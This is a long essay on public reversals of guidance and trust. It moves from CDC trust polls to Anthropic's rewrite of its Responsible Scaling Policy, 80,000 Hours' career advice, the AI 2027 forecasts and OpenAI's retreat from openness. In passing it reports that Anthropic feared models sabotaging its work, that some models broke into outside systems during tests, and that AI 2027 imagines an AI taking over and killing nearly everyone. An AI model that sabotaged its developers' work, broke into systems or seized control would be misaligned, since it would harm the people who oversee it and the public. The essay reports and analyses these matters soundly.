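| Axios | Childhood vaccine schedule | 71% (June) | 60% (March) |
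| Annenberg Public Policy Center | CDC's information on public health | 67% (February) | 60% (February) |

The 27-point fall in the Harvard poll stands out. In *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026), Annenberg's director, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, points out that respondents had just answered two political questions comparing the periods before and during the Trump administration. Those questions make partisan answers more likely. If earlier rounds of the poll did not begin the same way, part of the drop comes from the questionnaire.

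In the same poll, trust in the CDC had stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025. Republicans were the only group whose trust rose in the following year, from 63% to 67%. Scientific American's *Americans' trust in federal vaccine recommendations declines markedly under Trump* reports that in the Axios poll, by contrast, Republicans' trust in the vaccine schedule also slipped. Democrats' trust fell the most, from 81% to 66%.

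### Other explanations for the decline

Party loyalty explains who lost trust and when, but not what they were reacting to. One way to isolate the effect of reversals is to look at agencies that made none. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research and does not set the vaccine schedule. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, confidence in the NIH fell from 67% to 62% in the year to February 2026, almost as much as confidence in the CDC did. Most of the NIH's drop had happened by August 2025, before the CDC changed its advice on autism or hepatitis B. Confidence in the CDC reached its new level in December and was no lower in February, so the January cuts to the schedule had no visible effect of their own.

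This suggests that Americans were mainly judging the government. They also had more confidence in the agencies' career scientists (67%) than in their leaders (43%). The comparison is imperfect, because some people may have distrusted the NIH over what the CDC was doing. Distrust of the CDC could also have spread to state and local health departments, which lost 14 and 12 points in the Harvard poll even though many of them had kept the old vaccine advice.

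The pandemic may have reduced trust in health advice unrelated to COVID-19. Chido-Amajuoyi, Talluri and colleagues (2024), in *Change in Trust in US Government Health Agencies for Cancer Information*, found that the share of Americans who trusted government agencies for cancer information fell from 77.8% in 2020 to 70.1% in 2022, and from 82.7% to 69.6% among people under 35. Agencies had not reversed their cancer advice in any way that would explain this. But different people answered in the two years, and the survey cannot show whether they were reacting to changed advice, politics or two years of restrictions.

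Restrictions are a serious rival explanation for the loss of trust, because officials closed schools and restaurants and required masks and vaccines while they were changing their advice. A restaurant owner who went bankrupt had reason to resent health officials even if their advice had never changed. California banned outdoor dining in late 2020, and Reason reported that the state's health secretary then admitted the purpose was to discourage people from leaving home, not to stop an activity known to be dangerous. That rule would have reduced trust even if the state had defended it consistently.

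Overconfidence is hard to separate from reversals because a change of advice often exposes it. Yet some overconfident claims did damage without any reversal. In autumn 2020, then CDC director Robert Redfield said that masks offered better protection than a vaccine would. Reason also accuses Walensky of greatly exaggerating the risk of catching the virus outdoors. Anyone who checked such claims could lose trust in the CDC whether or not it later corrected them. Experiments suggest that confident advisers lose more trust than cautious ones when they are wrong.

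When researchers at Harvard asked 4,208 Americans in February 2022 why they did or didn't trust health agencies, those with less trust mainly said that the recommendations were politically influenced and inconsistent. So people do blame changing advice, although "inconsistent" can also mean that the CDC and a governor gave conflicting advice at the same time. In spring 2021, after the reversal of advice on masks, 52% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the CDC's recommendations, compared with 37% for the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the mask advice.

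## Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause

When an AI company weakens its safety policy, outsiders may accuse it of breaking a promise as well as giving bad advice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disappointed them at least three times. It let an early impression about its plans fade without comment, it narrowed a security standard through a changelog entry, and in February 2026 it openly rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped a commitment to pause. These cases are the closest thing in AI safety to a comparison of quiet and open reversals, because the organisation and much of the audience stayed the same. The comparison is rough, however, because the changes differed greatly in importance.

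### Predictions, recommendations and promises

Suppose a friend tells you that she expects to be in town on Saturday, that you should hire a van, and that she will help you move house. The first is a prediction, and she does you no wrong if her plans change. The second is a recommendation, and if she learns that the van company is unreliable, she should tell you before you pay. The third is a promise. Promises are useful because they hold even when the person who made them would rather do something else, so a change of mind is no excuse. Unless you release her, she needs a strong reason to break her promise, and even then she owes you early notice and perhaps some help finding a replacement.

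Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) combined a prediction, a recommendation and a promise. Anthropic optimistically predicted that governments would recognise the danger by the time AI became very capable. It recommended safeguards that would keep the risk low, and promised not to go ahead without them. Much of the argument about the 2026 rewrite comes from people who treat the whole policy as only one of these.

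### The impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier

Around 2022, several people came to believe that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. A commenter in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a 2024 online discussion, summed up the claims. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds AI safety work, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told him the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier". Senior staff had privately given AI safety researchers a similar impression, although nobody could quote them. Another person, who had talked to Amodei in October 2022, remembered a more detailed plan in which Anthropic would build the best models it could for safety research, but would release only its second-best ones and would wait for a competitor to move first.

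In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat its rivals on some tests. According to a summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, one critic argues that Anthropic's leaders misled early investors and staff, because the company described this model and later ones as frontier models. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that people made major life decisions based on a mistaken impression of the company, and that Anthropic must have known this and did not correct it.

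Others replied that Anthropic had never made such a promise in public. They said that the belief had spread by word of mouth and that investors were unlikely to have funded a plan to sell an inferior product. One remembered a much looser strategy of thinking carefully about when to release models. Another pointed out that Claude 3 was only about as good as a model OpenAI had released months earlier. Someone else thought that Anthropic had probably been right to push the frontier, but that its leaders had either been dishonest or had badly misjudged what they would do.

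Both sides may be remembering accurately. Amodei could have described the company's intentions, and listeners deciding whether to invest or take a job could have heard a promise. Without a written text, nobody can prove whether Anthropic broke its word. In 2024 people asked the company to clarify its intentions, and it could have settled the matter with a short statement of what the plan had been and why it had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on how carefully others behave but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, a tension he says Anthropic has tried to manage for six years.

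Anthropic's later promises mattered more because this argument was unresolved. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that serves people working on AI risk, says he repeatedly asked Anthropic employees about the frontier. He says they would tell him that, whatever vague things people had said about capabilities, the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it.

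### The if-then commitments and their escape clause

Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, expecting to fill them in later.

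If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to stop developing and deploying the model until they were. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate protection.

Anthropic's commitment to pause had an escape clause from the start. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, was much more permissive. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.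 Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

A clause written for emergencies therefore came to cover ordinary competition. Few readers would have noticed the change. Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research centre GovAI, found the clause in a footnote. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes what it calls the most notable changes in version 2 under eleven headings, but omits the wider escape clause. Of all the changes to the RSP, this one comes closest to a quiet reversal, and it weakened the promise that Anthropic withdrew 16 months later.

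### A narrower security standard in May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards.

The new version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which required the company to be able to stop certain people from stealing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee secretly working for a foreign government. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) called this "a minor revision" in its log of policy updates.

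The changelog gives the company's reasons. At this level, the main biological danger is that many people will get access to an unguarded model. This is more likely to happen through people bypassing its safeguards than through theft, which only a few employees could carry out. Anthropic's main worry about the other ability that triggered ASL-3, doing the work of a junior AI researcher, was that the model itself might sabotage the company's work.

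An outside safety researcher publicly disagreed the day after the release. He argued that the new exclusion seemed to cover any employee who could use the systems that process model weights, possibly a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into companies through employees' accounts, so a company that can't stop its own staff may not be able to stop criminals either. The timing also suggested to him that Anthropic had failed to meet the old standard when it found that Opus 4 required it, though he accepted that there could be an innocent explanation, such as temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. He praised Anthropic for publishing a comparison of the old and new wording, and thought most other companies had worse policies.

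Another commenter replied that companies understand a risk better as it gets closer, so an honest company will sometimes conclude at the last minute that its standard was too strict. This is true, but outsiders can't distinguish that company from one that is weakening its standard because it is about to fail to meet it. Anthropic explained why the new standard was good enough, but not why it had made the change that week.

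Whether the revision was minor also depends on how people had read the old standard. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the RSP, says even people who followed the policy closely disagreed about what it required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had always assumed a less demanding standard, so the revision changed very little for them. Under the stricter reading, Anthropic had given up a protection just before it would have had to provide it.

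Critics called this change quiet, although the log records the old wording, the reason for the change and what now applies. The log is public, but only people who check it see the entry. Someone did within about a week, so Anthropic gained little from the low profile and still had to answer an accusation of secrecy.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The table is based mainly on Williams and Freund's comparison.

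| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only in certain cases that depend on competitors |
| Current ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Protecting model weights from foreign states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels of ability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that can do a junior AI researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such requirement |
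| Reports | Separate reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some unreleased models |
| Plans | Broad standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific goals, which are not binding |

The new policy recommends measures that every frontier developer would have to take to keep the risk of catastrophe low. It also has a shorter list of measures that Anthropic promises to take whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had weaker ones, but now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

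The remaining commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic must match their overall level of safety. One careless competitor close to the frontier would therefore release Anthropic from both commitments.

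### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. A commitment to pause alone could therefore leave everyone less safe.

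Williams and Freund largely accept this argument. But any company that considers itself more careful than its competitors could use it, and most companies probably do. One critic objected that a developer who speeds up to keep up with reckless ones is no longer cautious. Williams and Freund add that, if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

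Another reason was that the commitment gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, since doing so could have forced it to pause, perhaps for years. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the temptation to make them.

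The company's own records make this worry plausible. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing a junior researcher's job. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. A company in that position should not be the only judge of whether it has to stop. Removing the requirement to stop is one solution. Anthropic could also have kept the requirement and let somebody else decide when it applied, though Karnofsky says that suitable outside reviewers barely exist.

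Anthropic also says that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were too ambiguous to persuade them. Meanwhile, US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards may also have been impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cites a RAND report that concluded that nobody can currently secure model weights against the most capable states.

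These are good reasons to revise predictions and recommendations, but they are weaker reasons for breaking a promise, because several were foreseeable. The promise was valuable because competitors might not stop and governments might not act. Karnofsky writes that in 2023, when he was helping the research group METR develop the idea of such policies, he already thought that protection against foreign states was unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. He thought it was still worth agreeing that the protection was desirable, and that companies would "figure something out" later. That is a sensible way to make a recommendation, but people who make a promise should believe they can keep it. Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic then, so his account doesn't show what its leaders believed.

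### How open each change was

| Change | Announced it | Named the old position | Gave a reason | Said what applies now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier impression, after 2022 | No | No | No | In part, through the RSP |
| Wider escape clause, October 2024 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Narrower security standard, May 2025 | In a log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |

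Version 3.0 was by far the most open of these changes. Anthropic published a long announcement that listed which of its hopes for the RSP had failed, but the announcement does not contain the word "pause". It describes "more realistic unilateral commitments" and a separation of company plans from industry recommendations, and readers have to infer that Anthropic no longer promises to stop. The policy itself is clearer. It explains that the previous RSP committed the company to keeping risks acceptable whatever other developers did, and that Anthropic cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. Karnofsky was more direct still in a personal post on the same day, calling the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version.

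### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky says the original RSP was always meant to be a first version. He had expected to revise it heavily, and was frustrated that people treated it as sacred. He thinks critics should judge each change on its merits, without assuming that weakening a commitment is bad in itself. Otherwise, he argues, people become afraid to make mistakes, admit them or change things that aren't working. He also accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for this.

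He is right about the parts of the RSP that were predictions or recommendations. Nobody should have to defend a bad test for dangerous abilities just because it appeared in the first version. The experiments on scientists who admit errors suggest that audiences can accept this kind of correction. But if Anthropic keeps a promise only when doing so still seems best, outsiders gain nothing from the promise.

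Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and that none said it applied only if competitors adopted similar policies. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whom he remembers as consistent. He objects that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself, and says Anthropic should have told people that the RSP was an internal policy, published for transparency, and that it might change.

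Karnofsky replies that changing the policy was far from easy. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year. This shows that the RSP restrained the company somewhat, but the power to lift that restraint belonged to Anthropic's own executives and board. Ordinarily, the person who receives a promise decides whether to release the person who made it, but when a company makes a promise to the public, nobody outside has that power unless the company gives it to them.

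A footnote to the old commitment warned that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. This escape clause is the best defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but the company did not use it. The new policy says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which responsible developers pause while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Even with the clause, the old commitment was stronger than the new policy. Mowshowitz points out that the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only in response to another company, whereas Anthropic may now cross a dangerous threshold first.

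Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic needed the clause, but decided against it because other companies might then learn that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Acting early also let Anthropic give people notice before any model required a decision, and notice is one of the things owed by someone who can't keep a promise. Mowshowitz agrees that this was better than breaking the promise silently or rewriting it just before a release, and thanks the company for its honesty. But he says that people relied on the promise, and that being candid about breaking it does not cancel the consequences. He finds it odd to treat outsiders' anger as a reason for making fewer commitments, since that anger was the only way to enforce this one. He suggests that Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do things, not "committed" to them.

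Karnofsky's worry about punishing candour is compatible with Mowshowitz's insistence on a penalty. Critics can penalise an open withdrawal and still encourage honesty, as long as they penalise a concealed one more harshly.

There is less evidence that people relied on the promise than the argument suggests. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, and who made important plans because of it. Habryka estimates that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding went into plans of this general kind, in which researchers would measure dangerous abilities and companies would commit to act on the results. Another researcher thought that estimate was too high. Measurements of what AI can do are also useful even if no company has promised anything. Some people probably took jobs at Anthropic or supported it partly because of the RSP, but nobody has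 counted them.

Williams and Freund's first reaction to the withdrawal was "rather negative", mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it on paper and used the escape clause when necessary, or dropped it openly and offered something else. They prefer the last option. They had never thought a pause likely, so they lost less from the withdrawal than people who had believed Anthropic would pause. They also warn that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, since the new policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

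The disagreement can be roughly quantified using the earlier example, in which a broken promise cut an observer's belief that an organisation is reliable from 50% to 12.5%. If the circumstances were so difficult that half of all reliable companies would also have withdrawn this promise, the belief would fall only to about 42%. Williams and Freund should be closer to 42%, because they find the collective action problem convincing, while someone who thinks Anthropic could have foreseen the problem in 2023 should be closer to 12.5%.

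### Reactions and later changes

Nobody appears to have measured trust in Anthropic before and after any of these changes. The reactions come from people who chose to write about them, most of whom had followed the company for years. In February 2026 Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the US Department of War, and even Mowshowitz gave it credit for that, so it would have been hard to separate the effects of the two events in a survey.

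The Wall Street Journal's headline was that Anthropic "dials back AI safety commitments", and Mowshowitz says almost all mainstream coverage took the same view. Anthropic's distinction between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry had little effect on the headlines. Nine months later, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company faced "mounting criticism" from an AI safety community that had once been its closest ally. The rewrite was only one of several possible causes, since by then people were also criticising Anthropic over models that had broken into outside systems during tests.

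Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Eleven of those companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on the RSP. Some other AI companies have also retreated from safety commitments, but it is hard to show that Anthropic's example caused this because they all face the same competition.

Anthropic has revised the RSP four more times and logged each revision with an explanation. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

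One of the July changes weakened a promise from February. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal cuts. The company cited its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. The explanation is reasonable and the change was reported openly, but it also supports the critics who expected the new commitments to shrink too.

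Anthropic has kept other parts of the new arrangement. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards and comparing it with the outside testers it pays to do the same. Unlike the participants who read a psychologist's promises of reform, outsiders can at least see whether the reports appear, although Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met its goals.

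By autumn 2026, Anthropic's leaders were arguing for a slower pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a new roadmap goal to publish a policy framework on how fast AI research should go. In his November essay, Amodei calls for laws that would require risk assessments, testing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. This partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic wasn't doing enough to solve the collective action problem. At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when adequate safeguards are in place. If companies or governments adopted such limits, a promise to slow down would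 no longer depend on one company's willingness to fall behind.

On 30 November Anthropic did slow down alone. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company held back its next model to improve its protections, and that Amodei said the delay could be longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause applies to general release, so it is narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the decision may have cost the company less than people expected when they argued about the RSP.

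The delay counts against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic gave up the promise because it would never hold a model back. In April, Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to meet that test, but a delay well into 2027 might.

In his essay, Amodei also rejects a halt to AI development because he believes that companies can build AI safely, but he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under the 2023 policy, a measured ability was supposed to trigger a pause, and outsiders could at least dispute the measurement. The trigger is now what Anthropic believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their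 job. If he is right, outsiders have little basis for judging what would change Amodei's mind. They can treat his statement as a sincere prediction, but they couldn't easily tell if Anthropic had failed to act on it.

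## Other reversals in AI safety: career advice, forecasts and open release

Anthropic had made a promise, but most of the other guidance AI safety organisations have revised was advice, forecasts or stated principles, which they could change without breaking their word. Some were much more open about the changes than others, and events have already tested some of their old and new positions.

### Career advice from 80,000 Hours

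80,000 Hours published an article in June 2023 on whether people who worry about AI should work at the companies building the most capable models. Someone who takes such a job might make the models safer, or might mostly help the company move faster.

80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the article in May 2024. Several safety-focused employees had resigned from OpenAI that spring, and a public outcry had made the company stop using financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours published the new version in August, with a note that the events of the past year had made it more concerned about these jobs. It concluded that "it's complicated". It recommended some roles in safety research, policy and information security, and advised against most work that mainly speeds up progress towards very powerful AI. It also told readers to be willing to leave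 if they came to think their work was harmful.

The change made the advice more cautious but did not fully reverse it. But some readers had already taken such jobs, and leaving is harder than not applying. The 2024 article warned that pay schemes often reward people for staying, and that colleagues can gradually persuade a newcomer to take the risks less seriously. Someone who reads the warning a year into the job may already have been affected by both. It is unclear how many people took these jobs because of 80,000 Hours.

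The 2024 version also cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of how a responsible company could lead the industry. Eighteen months later Anthropic withdrew the policy's commitment to pause. The archive on the 80,000 Hours website lists no update to the article since August 2024.

80,000 Hours made an earlier and more painful change after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. It had presented FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, as a model of "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. In May 2023, 80,000 Hours published a post on how its advice had changed. It said that featuring Bankman-Fried had been a mistake, put more emphasis on good character and the dangers of ambitious plans, and stood by most of its other advice. By then, some readers had spent years in finance because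 of the older advice, and the post could help them only with later decisions. 80,000 Hours also keeps a public page of its mistakes, where it admits that it let people associate it too closely with earning to give.

80,000 Hours announced in April 2025 that it would concentrate on AI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had kept researching careers in many other fields. It now thought companies might plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2030. Five years earlier, most of its staff would have predicted a much later date. It would keep its old articles online but promote some of them less, and do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It called the decision a bet that might fail, and said it would decide in advance which signs should make it reconsider.

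Readers objected less to 80,000 Hours' reasons for focusing on AI than to losing a trusted adviser on many causes. One wrote that it had spent thirteen years building a reputation that newer groups could not quickly replace, and that it should have started the AI work under a new name. A staff member replied that the website didn't reflect how urgent the organisation believed AI to be, and that the organisation wanted to be honest about this. A year later, someone who had been sceptical of the shift wrote that the speed of AI progress had changed their mind.

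The announcement from 80,000 Hours was unusually complete, and it named other organisations for people interested in animals or other causes. But nobody plans to keep the site's articles for those readers up to date. In late 2026 the site's menu still listed global health, factory farming and climate change among its "core problems", so a newcomer could easily assume that 80,000 Hours was still researching careers in all of them.

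### The dates in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, the AI then kills nearly everyone. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The scenario reached a far larger audience than most AI safety research, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it.

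The year in the title, 2027, was the mode of the authors' forecast, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. It was not the median, the date by which they thought AGI had an even chance of having arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total reaches 50%.

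The table shows the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, mostly as listed in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) announced in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
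|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The title was already out of date when the scenario came out. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the work began, but he had moved it to 2028 two months before publication, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland explains in episode 50 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. He also says that the title drew more attention to the date than the team had expected, and that some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median.

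### A paid correction and an unannounced one

In June 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal published a long attack on the mathematical model behind the dates. One complaint was that the model allowed the length of the tasks AI can complete to grow faster than exponentially, with little evidence for the particular curve. Another was that a graph the team had shared on Twitter did not represent the model's usual output.

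Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes. They agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve and promised to explain more clearly how they had adjusted some figures. They still thought AI could plausibly outperform human programmers by 2027. They first replied that the critique would not change their overall median much, then edited the reply to say it might. In July Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

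Paying a critic makes it hard to pretend that the criticism was worthless, so this was a good way to correct an error. But titotal had also noticed that the team had already replaced the forecast on its website with one that gave later dates, without announcing the change. Lifland apologised for "quietly updating" it. An organisation can evidently make a quiet revision without meaning to hide anything, because writing an announcement takes longer than changing the page.

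The discussion also showed a conflict between research and persuasion. One reader complained that the technical detail made the dates look calculated, when they depended heavily on the authors' intuitions. Lifland conceded that a prominent disclaimer might have helped. He had hesitated to add one because people outside the field might then dismiss a forecast he thought was informative, but he admitted that this might be a rationalisation. Sandman's public health clients had the same worry about candour, though few would have admitted it to a critic in public.

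### How later dates became a story of retreat

Around the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates, which newspapers reported as a retreat in early January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian article, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek published *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) a day later.

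Kokotajlo had moved his median by about two and a half years since April. But the AI Futures Project objected that several articles had compared the old mode with a new median, which adds a year to the apparent shift even if nobody has changed their mind. Some had also attributed the figures on the model's home page to Kokotajlo, though they came from Lifland's assumptions. Anyone who compared the year in the title with Lifland's January median would think the forecast had slipped by seven and a half years, three times the actual change in Kokotajlo's median. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently, and it put Kokotajlo's figures on the home page instead.

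The group had disclosed the change. Kokotajlo had posted new medians in August and November 2025, and on 22 November the group added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year and that the medians were later. But the title still contained 2027, the only number most people knew. A reporter with an old number and a new one will naturally write about the difference, regardless of any notes published in between. The group did not promise quarterly updates until April 2026, after the story had spread.

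In January 2026 Lifland expected AGI 25 years sooner than he had in 2021. But readers who first heard of the forecasts in April 2025 saw only the last few revisions, which moved the expected date later.

In April Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction and moved their median dates earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than they had expected. Their post, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", gave the old and new figures side by side with a reason for each adjustment. In August they moved the dates slightly earlier again.

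The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its automated ones. They gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of surpassing top experts at virtually all intellectual work before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's contribution. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given so much acceleration by November less than a 4% chance. They said the model had been wrong, offered tentative explanations and warned that they had written the post quickly.

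In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are now updating too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with that position. His main objection is that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where progress may depend on data that is slow to collect. If he is right, the authors may have to move their dates later again, and the press would probably report it as it did in January.

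In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, which calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Someone who knows only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily mistake this recommendation for a forecast and conclude that the group had pushed its prediction back by thirteen years.

### OpenAI and open release

OpenAI publicly committed to openness when it launched in December 2015. Its founders wrote that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. But in a private email from January 2016, which OpenAI released in 2024 during a dispute with Elon Musk, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He explained that "open" meant everybody should benefit from the technology, and did not require sharing the science.

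OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce how much it published. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model for disinformation and spam. Over the next nine months it released three larger versions, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Headlines described GPT-2 as "too dangerous" to release, and critics have cited it as a false alarm ever since.

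When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it no longer published even the size of its best model. Sutskever said of the original approach, in an interview with The Verge, "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that releasing powerful models openly was unwise. He also said that competition was, for the time being, a bigger reason for the secrecy than safety. His admission of error was unusually blunt, but he made it only in an interview, more than three years after the company had begun to restrict access to its models.

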